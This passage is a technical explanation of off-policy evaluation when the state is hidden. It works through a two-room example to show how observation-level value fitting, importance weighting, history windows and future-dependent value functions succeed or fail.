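In the log, the fitted values are too low in room A and too high in room B, and for each signal the two errors cancel. The target policy never enters room B, so under that policy nothing cancels the errors in room A. They add up to $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$, which is the gap between 0.68 and 1.

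The minimax guarantee fails at its first step, which requires the residual to be the same under both policies. At $y=1$, the residual is 0 in the log and 0.2 under the target policy. The later step that turns the helper's score into a mean squared residual still works, but it measures the residual in the log instead of the one under the target policy.

### Weighting the observations gives the same answer

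An analyst might switch to the other minimax method, which learns a density ratio instead of a value function. The target policy produces $y=1$ with probability 0.8 and the log contains it with probability 0.5, so the ratio is $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$. For $y=0$ it is $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$. The weighted average reward is

$$0.4 \times 1.6 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.4 \times 1 = 0.68,$$

where the two terms come from the episodes in room A with $y=1$ and with $y=0$.

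These ratios are correct for the signals, and they satisfy the balance equation for every function of $y$. But the correct ratio for the rooms is 2 in room A and 0 in room B. The ratio of 1.6 is the average of those two numbers over the logged episodes with $y=1$, 80% of which are in room A. Because the weight of 1.6 applies equally to these episodes in both rooms, it changes how much that signal counts but not the proportion of its episodes that come from each room.

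The doubly robust combination also returns 0.68, because the residual averages zero at each signal and so adds nothing. It needs either the value function or the density ratio to be correct, but here both are wrong as functions of the true state, for the same reason.

*A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) warns that replacing the state with the observation biases both kinds of estimator. It considers a confounded log, but the bias can also arise without confounding, as in the two-room example.

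### The logging policy determines what an observation stands for

The general cause is that an observation can come from several latent states, whose probabilities depend on the policy. To write the resulting error exactly, suppose the logging and target policies are both memoryless. Let $P_b(s \mid o)$ be the probability of latent state $s$ given observation $o$ at a given step under the logging policy, and $P_e(s \mid o)$ the same probability under the target policy. Let $\delta_h(s,o)$ be the Bellman residual conditional on both $s$ and $o$.

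The pair $(s,o)$ does have the Markov property, so the error identity holds for $\delta_h(s,o)$. A zero observation-level residual means that $\sum_s P_b(s \mid o)\,\delta_h(s,o) = 0$ for every observation. Subtracting this zero from the error identity gives

$$J(\pi_e) - \mathbb{E}\left[\hat V_1(o_1)\right] = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_e}\left[\sum_s \big(P_e(s \mid o_h) - P_b(s \mid o_h)\big)\,\delta_h(s,o_h)\right].$$

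The estimate is therefore wrong only if both the policies produce different mixtures of latent states behind the same observation and the residual differs between those latent states. For example, an unrecorded detail that has no effect on rewards or later observations causes no error.

In the two-room example, we can vary the mixture by changing how often the logging policy goes Left. The environment and the target policy stay the same, so the true value is 1 in every row:

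| Probability of Left in the log | Fitted value of $y=1$ | Fitted value of $y=0$ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four fits have zero observation-level residual. A more accurate signal also reduces the error. With the coin-toss log, raising the signal's accuracy from 80% to 99% gives an estimate of 0.98.

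Learning algorithms can converge to such wrong answers. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) describes a result that Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning Q-functions, converges even when its input is not a true state. The result assumes, among other things, that the logging policy leads to a stable long-run distribution over latent states, observations and actions. Convergence is therefore not evidence that the limit is the right value.

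*Commit to the Bit* (Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach, 2026) clarifies what the limit means. It studies environments in which several latent states always produce the same observation. The two-room example fits if we count each combination of room and signal as one latent state. The paper's algorithm is a version of Q-learning that keeps the same action, or the same random rule for choosing one, until the observation changes. The paper proves that this algorithm learns exact values for a modified environment. In that environment, when the agent enters an observation, its latent state is drawn from the average mixture that the logging policy produces for that observation, regardless of where the agent came from.

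With this modification, the room in the two-room example is A 80% of the time when the signal is 1, even after Left. The fitted value of 0.68 is the correct value of going Left in the modified environment, but not in the original one.

Eberhard and colleagues also identify a class of environments, which they call quasi-Markov, where the modification changes nothing. In these environments, the mixture of latent states on entering an observation depends only on that observation, not on the previous state and action. They show that the observation-level value then equals the true value for every policy that reacts only to the current observation. Hidden state therefore causes no error in the value, provided the log comes from a policy that commits to its choice as described above. The two-room example is not quasi-Markov, because Left reaches both signals through room A and Right reaches them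 through room B.

### Changing the mixture with past action ratios

If the wrong mixture is the problem, one could reweight the log to correct it. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, White and White, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of correction. A posterior correction uses the action ratio at the current step, so it only affects what happens from there on. A prior correction multiplies the ratios of the earlier actions, which adjusts for how the episode reached the current step.

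The calculation that gave 0.68 uses only posterior corrections. With a prior correction, each episode's weight at the second step is 2 if it went Left and 0 if it went Right. Only episodes from room A remain, so both signals get a fitted value of 1 and the estimate is 1. Prior correction also works in general, because weighting by the product of past ratios turns $P_b(s \mid o)$ into $P_e(s \mid o)$, and the error formula then gives zero.

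But this brings back the product of action ratios that Bellman-residual methods were meant to avoid. Patterson and colleagues report that a learning algorithm with full prior corrections has unacceptably high variance in practice. The analyst could instead estimate the density ratio of the states directly if the state were visible, but when it is hidden, they can only estimate the ratio of the observations. Reweighting by that ratio doesn't change the mixture of hidden states behind each observation.

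Patterson and colleagues also discuss a compromise called emphatic weighting, which was designed to keep learning stable when the value function is approximate. It uses sums of products of recent action ratios. In the simplest undiscounted form, the weight at each step is 1 plus the last action ratio times the previous weight. In the two-room example, the weight at the second step is 3 after Left and 1 after Right. The fitted values become $1.2/1.3 = 0.92$ for $y=1$ and $0.3/0.7 = 0.43$ for $y=0$, and the estimate rises to 0.82. This is closer to 1, but the mixture still includes room B.

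### When the two policies are the same

If the target policy is the logging policy, the two mixtures are identical at every step, so the error formula gives zero. In the two-room example, the fitted values are still 0.8 and 0.2 and each signal occurs half the time, so the estimate of the logging policy's value is 0.5, which is correct.

In a numerical example in *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation*, the target policy chooses between two actions at random, and the logging policy matches its action to the latent state with probability $1-\varepsilon$. Setting $\varepsilon = 0.5$ removes the confounding but also makes the logging policy identical to the target policy. The naive method's bias would disappear at that setting even if hidden state alone could cause bias elsewhere, so its disappearance would not show that bias requires confounding.

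A correct overall value doesn't make the values at single observations reliable. The fitted value of 0.8 for $y=1$ is an average over the two rooms, so someone who used it to judge an episode that had gone Left would be too pessimistic.

With more steps, the fitted value need not even be the average future reward after an observation. Eberhard and colleagues give an example with a corridor of $k$ squares that all look the same and a policy that always moves right. Each move into a corridor square gives a reward of $-1$, and leaving at the far end gives $k$. For $k=9$, the remaining reward is 1 from the first square, 2 from the second, and so on up to 9 from the last. It is 0 from the starting square just outside the corridor.

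The policy visits each corridor square once per episode, so someone who knows only that the agent is in the corridor should expect a remaining reward of 5 on average. But the Bellman equation at the level of observations treats the corridor as a single state. The agent stays in it on 8 of 9 moves and leaves on the ninth:

$$v = \tfrac89(v - 1) + \tfrac19 \times 9, \qquad\text{so } v = 1.$$

This is the value at the entrance, and using it gives the correct total for the whole episode from the starting square, $-1 + 1 = 0$. It does not correctly predict the expected return from a random moment in the corridor.

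The guarantee for identical policies also requires a finite horizon, or at least a log that weights steps the way the value does. In an infinite task with discounting, analysts usually fit one value function to all steps together. Suppose a process gives a reward of 1 on its first step and 0 afterwards, and its observation is always blank. Its value from the start is 1. If the log contains 1,000 steps from each episode, the average reward is 0.001. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the fitted value is $0.001/(1-0.9) = 0.01$, even though the policy being evaluated also generated the log. The estimate is too low because 999 of every 1,000 logged steps come after the only reward.

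### A Bellman error that no amount of data can determine

So far, the analyst has minimised the residual given the observation. The guarantees use the residual given the true state, but the analyst cannot simply minimise that instead, because the data may not determine this state-level Bellman error. Patterson and colleagues and Eberhard and colleagues both credit Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook (2018, section 11.6) with showing this.

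The counterexample uses two processes with no actions, so there is no difference between policies to correct for. Each emits one of two observations, red or blue.

- In the plain process, there are only two states. Red pays 0 and leads to blue. Blue either pays $-1$ and stays blue or pays $+1$ and returns to red, with probability one half each.
- In the split process, two different latent states both look blue. Red pays 0 and leads to either of them with equal chance. The "exit" state always pays $+1$ and returns to red. The "waiting" state always pays $-1$ and leads to the exit state or back to itself with equal chance.

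Both processes produce a single red followed by a run of blues. Every blue has reward $-1$ except the last, which has reward $+1$. In both processes, a run of exactly $k$ blues has probability $2^{-k}$. The observations and rewards therefore have the same distribution in both, so no analysis of them can tell the processes apart.

The candidate that assigns 0 to both colours has zero Bellman error in the plain process, because the residual is $\frac12(-1) + \frac12(+1) = 0$ at blue and 0 at red. In the split process, the residual is $+1$ in the exit state and $-1$ in the waiting state. The process spends a third of its time in each of its three states, so the mean squared residual is $2/3$.

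The best candidate differs too. Let $u$ be the value of red and $v$ the value of blue, which must be the same for both blue states because they look alike. In the split process, the Bellman error is

$$\tfrac13\left[(\gamma v - u)^2 + (1 + \gamma u - v)^2 + (-1 + \gamma v - v)^2\right].$$

For $\gamma = 0.9$, its minimum is 0.52, at about $u = -0.33$ and $v = 0.17$. In the plain process, the minimum is at $u = v = 0$. To minimise the state-level Bellman error, an analyst would need to know which process produced the data, but can't determine this from the data.

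Minimising the Bellman residual would be undesirable here because it gives red a negative value in the split process, when the true value is 0 in both processes. The negative value reduces the residual in the exit state but creates a new one in red.

Even a second independent sample would have to start from the same blue state as the first, and the analyst doesn't know which blue state that was. This problem is therefore different from double sampling, which a helper function would solve.

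The same textbook passage shows that the mean squared error of the values has a milder version of the problem. A stream of rewards of 0 and 2 in random order, with the same observation every time, could come from one state with a random reward or from two states with fixed rewards that follow each other at random. If only the immediate reward counts, a candidate value of 1 has zero error in the one-state case and a mean squared error of 1 in the two-state case. The data can't determine the error, but the best candidate is 1 in both cases. With the Bellman error, the data can't determine the best candidate either.

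### Two versions that the data can determine

Patterson and colleagues reply that the counterexample gives the helper too much information. The candidate value function sees only the colour, while the state-level Bellman error amounts to letting the helper see the full state. They restrict the helper to the same inputs as the candidate. If $x$ stands for those inputs and $e$ for the one-sample residual, their identifiable Bellman error is

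$$\max_h\ \mathbb{E}\left[2e\,h(x) - h(x)^2\right],$$

where $h$ can be any function of $x$. As with the earlier helper functions, the maximum is the mean square of the average residual, but now given $x$ instead of the state. In the split process, the helper must give one value to both blue states. Their residuals of $+1$ and $-1$ average to zero, and the identifiable Bellman error of the zero candidate is 0, just as in the plain process.

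The identifiable version can never exceed the state-level Bellman error, because it takes the maximum over a smaller set of helpers. Patterson and colleagues describe restricting the helper as a projection. If the projection reduces the errors in some state to zero, those errors have no effect on the fit. This happens to the errors in rooms A and B when the helper depends only on $y$.

Eberhard and colleagues arrive at almost the same quantity without a helper. Their Bellman risk is

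$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(v(o) - \mathbb{E}\left[r + v(o') \mid o\right]\right)^2\right],$$

where $o'$ is the next observation, and the inner average conditions on the observation where the Bellman error conditions on the latent state. If both quantities weight the latent states in the same way and the helper is unrestricted, they are equal. Eberhard and colleagues prove that two processes with the same distribution of data have the same Bellman risk for every candidate, as long as the distribution of latent states settles down over time. The proof is short, because the definition involves only observations and rewards.

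The colour processes and the nine-square corridor show how much the choice of quantity matters:

| Quantity | Conditions on | Zero candidate, plain process | Zero candidate, split process | Best single value for the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared value error | Latent state | 0 | 2/3 | 5 |
| Bellman error | Latent state | 0 | 2/3 | 9 |
| Identifiable Bellman error or Bellman risk | Observation | 0 | 0 | 1 |

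Minimising the state-level Bellman error gives the corridor a value of 9, because only the last square's residual depends on that value. The starting square then gets $-1 + 9 = 8$, but its true value is 0. Minimising the Bellman risk instead gives it the correct value. So when the data come from the policy being evaluated, the Bellman risk is the better target in this example, and it is also the only one of the two that can be learned from the data.

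### Why a learnable error can still give the wrong value

Neither reply corrects the two-room estimate. The fitted values of 0.8 and 0.2 and the estimate of 0.68 at the start all have an identifiable Bellman error of exactly zero in the log. The data determine this error, but it describes the mixture of rooms that the logging policy produced.

The residual depends on the weighting. If we average over the target policy's visits instead, it is 0.2 at $y=1$ and 0.8 at $y=0$, and the identifiable Bellman error at the second step is $0.8 \times 0.2^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2 = 0.16$. The definition by Patterson and colleagues leaves the weighting of states open, but to get the target policy's weighting from the log, the analyst needs prior corrections or some other information about the hidden state. The learnability proof by Eberhard and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because it concerns processes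 with fixed dynamics and so compares data from a single source.

Uehara and colleagues conclude that the minimax methods for visible states no longer apply when the state is hidden. In their CartPole experiment, they use a version that treats the current observation as the state, but only as a baseline.

A better objective can't fix this if the method still treats each transition separately. The modified environment differs from the two-room environment in that the room depends on the signal and not on how the agent arrived. In both, Left leads to $y=1$ with probability 0.8 and Right with probability 0.2, and the average reward is 0.8 after $y=1$ and 0.2 after $y=0$. If we cut the logged episodes into single steps and shuffle them, the two logs are identical. But the target policy is worth 1 in one environment and 0.68 in the other, so no method that uses only the shuffled steps can be right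 in both.

The complete episodes do differ between the two environments. In the two-room environment, every episode that begins with Left ends with a reward of 1, whatever the signal. In the modified environment, 32% of such episodes end with a reward of 0. The log records which first action led to which final reward, and this is the information needed to correct the estimate, but treating $y$ as the state discards it.

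## Does using the whole history as the state solve the problem?

The two-room estimate becomes correct if the analyst treats everything recorded so far as the state. At the second step, the state is then the first action together with the signal. Every logged episode that went Left earned 1 whatever the signal was, and every episode that went Right earned 0. The fitted values are therefore 1 after Left and 0 after Right, and at the start the action ratios give

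$$0.5 \times 2 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 \times 0 = 1.$$

Using the whole history as the state restores the Markov property in any partially observed environment, because the next history is the current one with the latest observation and action added, so no earlier information is lost. *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) shows that the value of any policy then satisfies an ordinary Bellman equation, with the history in place of the state.

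Using the whole history also removes the cause of the error described in the previous section, where the two policies produced different mixtures of latent states for the same observation. Given the full history, the distribution over latent states is the belief, which is the same for both policies. The minimax guarantee for visible states therefore applies again, but its constant $C$, the largest density ratio, is now based on how often each policy produces the same history.

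### The density ratio becomes a product

Write $P_\pi(\tau_h)$ for the probability of a history under policy $\pi$. When we divide this probability for the target policy by that for the logging policy, the environment's part cancels, as it did for complete episodes. (The action probabilities are the same for every path that the latent state could have taken, so they factor out of the sum over paths.) This leaves

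$$\frac{P_{\pi_e}(\tau_h)}{P_{\pi_b}(\tau_h)} = \prod_{j=1}^{h-1} \frac{\pi_e(a_j \mid \tau_j, o_j)}{\pi_b(a_j \mid \tau_j, o_j)}.$$

This is the product of all earlier action ratios. Zhang and Jiang pointed out in 2024 that importance sampling uses this same product as its weight.

Suppose the logging policy chooses between two actions by coin toss and the target policy is deterministic. After 20 decisions, the ratio is $2^{20}$ (about a million) for histories that match the target policy and 0 for all others. About one episode in a million matches, so a log of a million episodes has a 39% chance of containing none. If every matching episode earned a reward of 1, importance sampling would need about 100 million episodes to reduce its typical error to 0.1.

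Most of those actions may not matter. For example, the first decision might be the choice between Left and Right, and the other 19 might be choices between two buttons that do nothing. If the log recorded the room, the density ratio for being in room A would be 2 throughout. But each sequence of button presses makes a different history, so the ratio over histories is still $2^{20}$. An analyst who knew that the buttons did nothing could ignore them, but analysts usually don't know this kind of fact when the state is hidden.

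The product of the action ratios is manageable if episodes are short or the policies are very similar. If every ratio is at most 1.1, the product is at most 6.7 after 20 decisions but can reach 190 million after 200.

### Why fitted-Q and minimax methods have the same problem

Fitted-Q evaluation and the minimax methods never multiply 20 ratios together, but they still face this "curse of horizon" because they fit their functions to the log, where only a millionth of the histories are ones the target policy would produce. A candidate that is wrong by 1 on all of those histories and right everywhere else has a mean squared error of about 0.000001 in the log, but its error under the target policy is 1.

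A helper function has the same difficulty, because a large residual on such rare histories adds almost nothing to its score. The error bound in the minimax guarantee is proportional to $\sqrt{C}$, so increasing the density ratio from 2 to $2^{20}$ makes the bound about 724 times as large, and offsetting this takes about 524,000 times as much data. Minimax weight learning would have to learn a function that equals about a million on a few histories and 0 on the rest.

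A regression can do much better than this if the analyst chooses the candidates well. For example, if the candidates were all functions of the first action alone, half of the log would be informative about the target policy. But choosing them that way requires knowing what matters in the environment. The result by Jia and colleagues described earlier shows that, in general, knowing only that a class contains the right function isn't enough to avoid exponential growth. Uehara and colleagues conclude that importance sampling, its doubly robust versions, fitted-Q evaluation and minimax methods all suffer from the curse of horizon when they use histories.

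Even if the target policy is memoryless and so ignores the history, the analyst needs the history to predict what the environment will do. In the two-room example, the target policy uses no information, but the analyst still needs the first action to work out the policy's value. Uehara and colleagues make the same point about policies with a short memory, for which only the entire history is guaranteed to have the Markov property.

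### Using only the recent past

One compromise is to keep only the last few steps, as game-playing agents commonly do. DQN, an agent that learned to play Atari games, used the last four frames as its input because a single frame shows where a ball is but not where it is heading. Uehara and colleagues also mention OpenAI Five, which played the game Dota 2 and used a window of 16.

These agents used windows to choose actions, and their developers could see from the scores whether a window was long enough. Off-policy evaluation has no such check because nobody has run the target policy.

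To see what can go wrong, add ten blank steps to the two-room example after the signal, and move the reward to the end of the last one. The episode now has 12 steps, with the choice at step 1 and the signal at step 2. There is nothing to choose in the blank steps, and the room stays the same. The analyst uses the current step and a fixed number of earlier steps as the state:

| Steps in the window | What the window contains at the last step | Estimate |
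|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Only blanks | 0.5 |
| 11 | The signal but not the first action | 0.68 |
| 12 | The first action and the signal | 1 |

With a window of ten or fewer steps, the fitted value at the last step is 0.5, because half of the logged episodes end in room A. The Bellman equation then propagates this value back to the start. Windows near the start contain the first action, but this doesn't help, because the method predicts the next fitted value instead of the final reward.

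Lengthening the window from one step to ten doesn't change the estimate. An analyst who tried each length might take this as a sign that the window was long enough, even though the estimate is only the value of the logging policy.

### When can the distant past be ignored?

Hu and Wager give conditions under which a window works, and calculate how much data it needs. They apply the window to the importance weights instead of the state. They estimate the long-run average reward per step, as in a health app that runs indefinitely, rather than the total for an episode. Both policies are memoryless.

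The data come from $n$ people over $T$ steps each. Write $\rho_{i,t}$ for person $i$'s action ratio at step $t$, and $r_{i,t}$ for the reward. The estimator weights each reward by the current action ratio and the $k$ before it:

$$\hat J_k = \frac{1}{n(T-k)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t=k+1}^{T} \left(\prod_{s=0}^{k} \rho_{i,t-s}\right) r_{i,t}.$$

On average, each weighted reward equals the reward that would have followed if the person had switched from the logging policy to the target policy $k$ steps earlier. If the effects of what happened before the switch have mostly worn off, this is close to the long-run reward under the target policy.

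The mixing assumption makes "worn off" precise. It requires that, for any two starting distributions over the full state, including the hidden part, one step under the same policy shrinks the distance between them to at most $e^{-1/t_0}$ times its initial value, where $t_0$ is the mixing time. The assumption is plausible for a user's mood, which might fade over a few days, but it fails in the lengthened two-room example because the room never changes within an episode.

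If expected rewards are at most $M$ in size, the bias is at most $2Me^{-k/t_0}$, so it falls as the window grows. The variance rises, because it is of order $e^{\zeta k}/(nT)$, where $e^\zeta$ is the largest possible action ratio. The best $k$ grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, and the mean squared error is then at most of order

$$(nT)^{-2/(t_0\zeta + 2)}.$$

(If people respond differently to the same policy, estimating its value for the whole population adds an error of order $1/n$, which longer records don't reduce.)

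So the error no longer depends exponentially on the length of the record, and longer records even help. But it can fall slowly. Suppose the largest action ratio is 2, as with a coin-toss log, and the mixing time is 5 steps. The table compares this with two cases in which the state is visible. The rates are for one long record:

| What the analyst has | Mean squared error is of order | Data needed to halve the typical error |
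|---|---|---|
| Visible state, bounded density ratio | $T^{-1}$ | 4 times as much |
| Visible state that regularly resets, density ratio may be unbounded | $T^{-2/(t_0\zeta+1)}$ | 22 times as much |
| Hidden state | $T^{-2/(t_0\zeta+2)}$ | 44 times as much |

Hu and Wager also prove that no other estimator can achieve a better rate under the same assumptions when the state is hidden. Their proof uses a chain of hidden states in which only the top one has a nonzero average reward, which may be positive or negative. A treated person usually moves up one place but occasionally returns to the bottom at random, while an untreated person always returns to the bottom. The target policy always treats. If the top is 20 places up and the logging policy treats half the time at random, the top state occurs about a million times less often in the log than it would under the target policy. The analyst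 can find runs of 20 treatments but can't see whether the person randomly returned to the bottom during one, so hiding the state makes the problem harder than the rare visits alone would.

In a simulation with 300 steps per person and a coin-toss log, the error first fell and then rose as Hu and Wager lengthened the window. The best $k$ rose from 3 to 5 as they increased the number of people from 100 to 900. Since the mixing time is usually unknown, they also tested a way to choose $k$ from the data. It computes a confidence interval for each window, starting with the longest, and keeps shortening the window while all the intervals so far have a value in common. In the simulation, this method came close to the best fixed choice. But it can only compare the windows it includes. In the lengthened two-room example, if even the longest window left out the first action, all the intervals would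 be centred near 0.5.

### Combining a small model with recent action ratios

Chaudhari, da Silva and colleagues (*Abstract Reward Processes*, 2024) use action ratios to build a small model. They sort states into a few groups, weight the logged transitions to estimate how the target policy would move between groups, and calculate the policy's value from this model. If they weight by the full product of past ratios, the estimate converges to the true value for any grouping, but its variance can still be very high. To reduce the variance, they keep only the latest $c$ ratios.

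They state that this causes no lasting bias if, under each policy, the last $c$ groups predict the next group as well as the whole sequence of groups does. The original two-room example suggests that this condition is too weak. If the groups are the start, the two signals and the two possible outcomes, the condition holds with $c=1$, because every episode has the same start and so the start adds nothing to the signal as a predictor. But the estimate using only the latest ratio is 0.68. The condition would need to account for past actions as well as past groups.

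Chaudhari and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks with visible states, including a model of sepsis treatment whose 747 states they reduced to as few as 16 groups. In all 12 cases, the best combination of grouping and $c$ had a smaller error than every existing method they compared, but an analyst would need to know the true value to identify that combination. The median combination did so in 7 of the 12 cases, which is probably a better guide to what to expect in practice. Finding good groupings automatically remains an open problem.

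### Beliefs as a shorter substitute for histories

The belief would be an ideal summary of the history. In the version with 19 useless buttons, there are more than 500,000 different button sequences after Left, but the belief is the same for all of them: room A with probability 1. Half of the logged episodes have this belief, as do all episodes under the target policy, so the density ratio over beliefs is 2 instead of $2^{20}$. (In other environments, nearly every history may lead to a different belief, and the analyst would have to group similar ones.)

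But Bayes' rule requires the probability of each new latent state given the old one and the action, and of each observation given the latent state. The log doesn't record latent states, so we can't estimate these probabilities by counting. Subramanian and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't know the environment therefore can't compute the belief. One option is to fit a model first, and Zhang and Jiang showed in 2025 that this can avoid some of the hardness that affects other methods.

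Even a complete simulator doesn't make beliefs easy to compute. Jiang (2025), in *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States*, considers simulators that can generate episodes but don't provide their probabilities. One exact method is to run the simulator many times and keep only the runs that reproduce the observed history. If the history contains 20 observations that each had a probability of one half, about one run in a million matches it. Estimating a policy's value from the start of an episode doesn't require the belief, because one can run the policy in the simulator. The belief is needed to start from the middle of a real episode or to check the simulator against real data.

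Jiang gives a method for choosing among approximate beliefs and shows that predicting the next observation well isn't always enough. In the two-room example, an approximate belief that gives each room a probability of one half predicts every blank observation perfectly, but predicts a final reward of 0.5 even after Left.

### Learning a summary from data

According to Subramanian and colleagues, a summary can replace the history if, together with the next action, it predicts both the expected reward and its own next value as well as the full history does. They call such a summary an information state. The full history and the belief both qualify, and sometimes a simpler summary does too. For a machine that wears out unseen between inspections, the condition at the last inspection and the time since then are enough, and computing them doesn't require knowing how fast the machine wears out.

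An approximate information state only has to meet these conditions roughly, so a neural network can learn one. Let $\varepsilon_h$ be the largest error in the expected reward at step $h$, and $\delta_h$ the largest error in the distribution of the next summary, measured as the sum of absolute differences in probability. For a policy that acts on the summary, the error in the value is at most

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \varepsilon_h + \sum_{h=1}^{H-1} \tfrac12 R_{h+1}\,\delta_h,$$

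where $R_{h+1}$ is the difference between the highest and lowest fitted values at the next step. With 20 steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and every error equal to 0.01, the bound is 1.15 on a scale of 0 to 20.

A window of recent steps is one such summary, with a fixed rule for what to keep. *Common Information based Approximate State Representations in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes work by Kara and Yüksel that bounds the loss from choosing actions based on such a window when the model is known.

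A learned summary could be much better than a window, because it could keep the first action and discard the blank steps. But the bound requires small errors for every history and action, whereas training on a log only makes them small on average. In the coin-toss log with 20 decisions, a summary's reward prediction could be off by 1 on every history that the target policy would produce, and its average error on the log would still be about one in a million. The bound therefore avoids the curse of horizon only by assuming that the summary is accurate.

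Researchers have mainly used this theory for choosing actions. Subramanian and colleagues trained their summaries while the agent interacted with the environment, so the agent could collect new data as its policy changed. *AURA* (2026) used the theory to analyse a compressed memory for robots. Success in these settings doesn't show that a summary learned from one policy's log would be accurate on the histories that another policy produces.

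## How can future observations stand in for the hidden state?

Whole histories make a poor state because almost no two episodes share one. The method of Uehara and colleagues instead learns a function of the few observations that follow each step, chosen so that its average matches the target policy's value. It uses the history only to check that function. Neither the observations nor the history has to reveal the hidden state.

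In the basic form of the method, both policies are memoryless, which we assume throughout this section.

### A value function of the future

Let $V_h(s_h)$ be the target policy's value from latent state $s_h$. We can't learn this function directly, because the log doesn't contain $s_h$. But the latent state influences the observations that follow. Write $f_h$ for the future from step $h$, or for just its first few observations and the actions between them. A future-dependent value function $U_h$ is any function that satisfies

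$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[U_h(f_h) \mid s_h\right] = V_h(s_h)$$

for every latent state in the log. The left side averages over futures that the logging policy produced, while the right side is the value of the target policy. $U_h$ is therefore not a forecast of the reward that follows a particular future, and some of its values may be impossible as rewards.

Both policies start from the same distribution of latent states. The average of $U_1(f_1)$ over the log is therefore the target policy's value, $J(\pi_e)$.

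In Zhang and Jiang's simple example, the two policies are the same and the observations and actions determine the rewards, so the total future reward is a future-dependent value function. If the policies differ, multiplying that total by the product of the action ratios from step $h$ onward also gives one, but this is importance sampling again. The hope is to find a future-dependent value function that doesn't involve this product.

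### Deriving the Bellman equation

The definition still refers to the latent state. Uehara and colleagues derive an equation without it in three steps:

1. The latent state has the Markov property, so the target policy's value satisfies the usual Bellman equation, with one action ratio $\rho_h = \pi_e(a_h \mid o_h)/\pi_b(a_h \mid o_h)$:
$$V_h(s_h) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[\rho_h\left(r_h + V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\right) \mid s_h\right].$$
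2. We replace both values with future-dependent value functions. On the right, this requires the next future $f_{h+1}$ to be independent of $s_h$, $o_h$ and $a_h$ once we know $s_{h+1}$. Otherwise, the action ratio could be correlated with the next future in a way that changes the average. The result is
$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[\rho_h\left(r_h + U_{h+1}(f_{h+1})\right) - U_h(f_h) \mid s_h\right] = 0.$$
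3. We average this equation over the latent states that are possible given the history $\tau_h$. This requires the history to be independent of $o_h$, $a_h$, $r_h$ and $f_{h+1}$ once we know $s_h$. The latent state then drops out:
$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[\rho_h\left(r_h + U_{h+1}(f_{h+1})\right) - U_h(f_h) \mid \tau_h\right] = 0.$$

Everything in the last equation is in the log. Both independence conditions can fail if the logging policy has memory, because its later actions may then depend on earlier events even when the latent state is fixed.

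The history stops before the current observation $o_h$ because including it would make the history overlap with the future $f_h$, and the independence in step 3 would then fail.

For any candidate $U$, let $\delta_h(s)$ be its Bellman residual conditional on the latent state, which is the left side of the equation in step 2. Zhang and Jiang write the residual conditional on the history as

$$\delta_h(\tau_h) = \sum_s P(s \mid \tau_h)\,\delta_h(s).$$

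The weights $P(s \mid \tau_h)$ are the belief, which, unlike the mixture behind the observation-level residual, doesn't depend on the logging policy.

### The solution for the two rooms

At the second step of the two-room example, the future is the signal $y$ and the history is the first action. There is no choice to make, so the action ratio is 1. The reward is always 1 after Left and 0 after Right. Conditioning on each action gives one equation:

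$$\text{Left:}\quad 0.8\,U(1) + 0.2\,U(0) = 1, \qquad\qquad \text{Right:}\quad 0.2\,U(1) + 0.8\,U(0) = 0.$$

The solution is $U(1) = 4/3$ and $U(0) = -1/3$. At the start, the action ratios of 2 for Left and 0 for Right give the estimate

$$0.5 \times 2 \times \left(0.8 \times \tfrac43 - 0.2 \times \tfrac13\right) = 1,$$

which is the true value. Here is how this function compares with the one that treats $y$ as the state:

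| Method | $y=1$ | $y=0$ | Average in room A | Average in room B | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal treated as the state | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Future-dependent value function | 4/3 | −1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No episode can earn 4/3 or −1/3, but these values exaggerate the signal just enough to offset its errors. In room A, the signal is 1 only 80% of the time, so $U(1)$ has to be greater than 1 for $U$ to average 1 there. Because the errors cancel within each room, it doesn't matter that the target policy never visits room B. The solution also stays the same if the logging policy goes Left nine times out of ten, whereas the fitted values of 0.8 and 0.2 would change.

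Such a short episode gives the method no advantage over importance sampling. The two estimates are identical on any log where the two equations have a unique solution.

The advantage over importance sampling appears in longer episodes. In the version with 20 decisions, the last 19 are between two buttons that do nothing, and the reward comes at the end. If the room emits a fresh signal before each of those 19, the function is still 4/3 and −1/3 at every step after the first, and each equation contains only one action ratio. A large-sample calculation shows that a typical error of 0.1 requires about 5,500 episodes if the first action serves as the history throughout. If each later step uses only the previous signal as its history, about 11,000 are needed, even though that signal is wrong one time in five. Importance sampling needs about 100 million for the same error.

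### The history as an instrument

Economists use a similar idea to estimate causal effects. Suppose we want to know how the price of fish affects sales. Comparing cheap and expensive days would be misleading, because people want more fish on holidays, which also raises the price. But storms at sea raise the price without changing how much fish people want. If sales are 10 units lower on stormy days and the price is 2 higher, each unit increase in price reduces sales by 5 units.

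The storm is an instrumental variable. It must be related to the price, and it must affect sales only through the price.

In the two-room example, the first action is the instrument. Going Left raises the average reward by 1 and the probability of $y=1$ by 0.6. The ratio is $1/0.6 = 5/3$, which equals $U(1) - U(0)$. An ordinary regression of the reward on the signal would give a slope of only 0.6, because the signal is an inaccurate measure of the room.

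In general, the history is a useful instrument if different histories make different latent states likely. It must also have no other effect, which is the independence condition in step 3. Economists often have to defend this requirement with outside knowledge, but here it follows from the Markov property of the latent state if the logging policy is memoryless.

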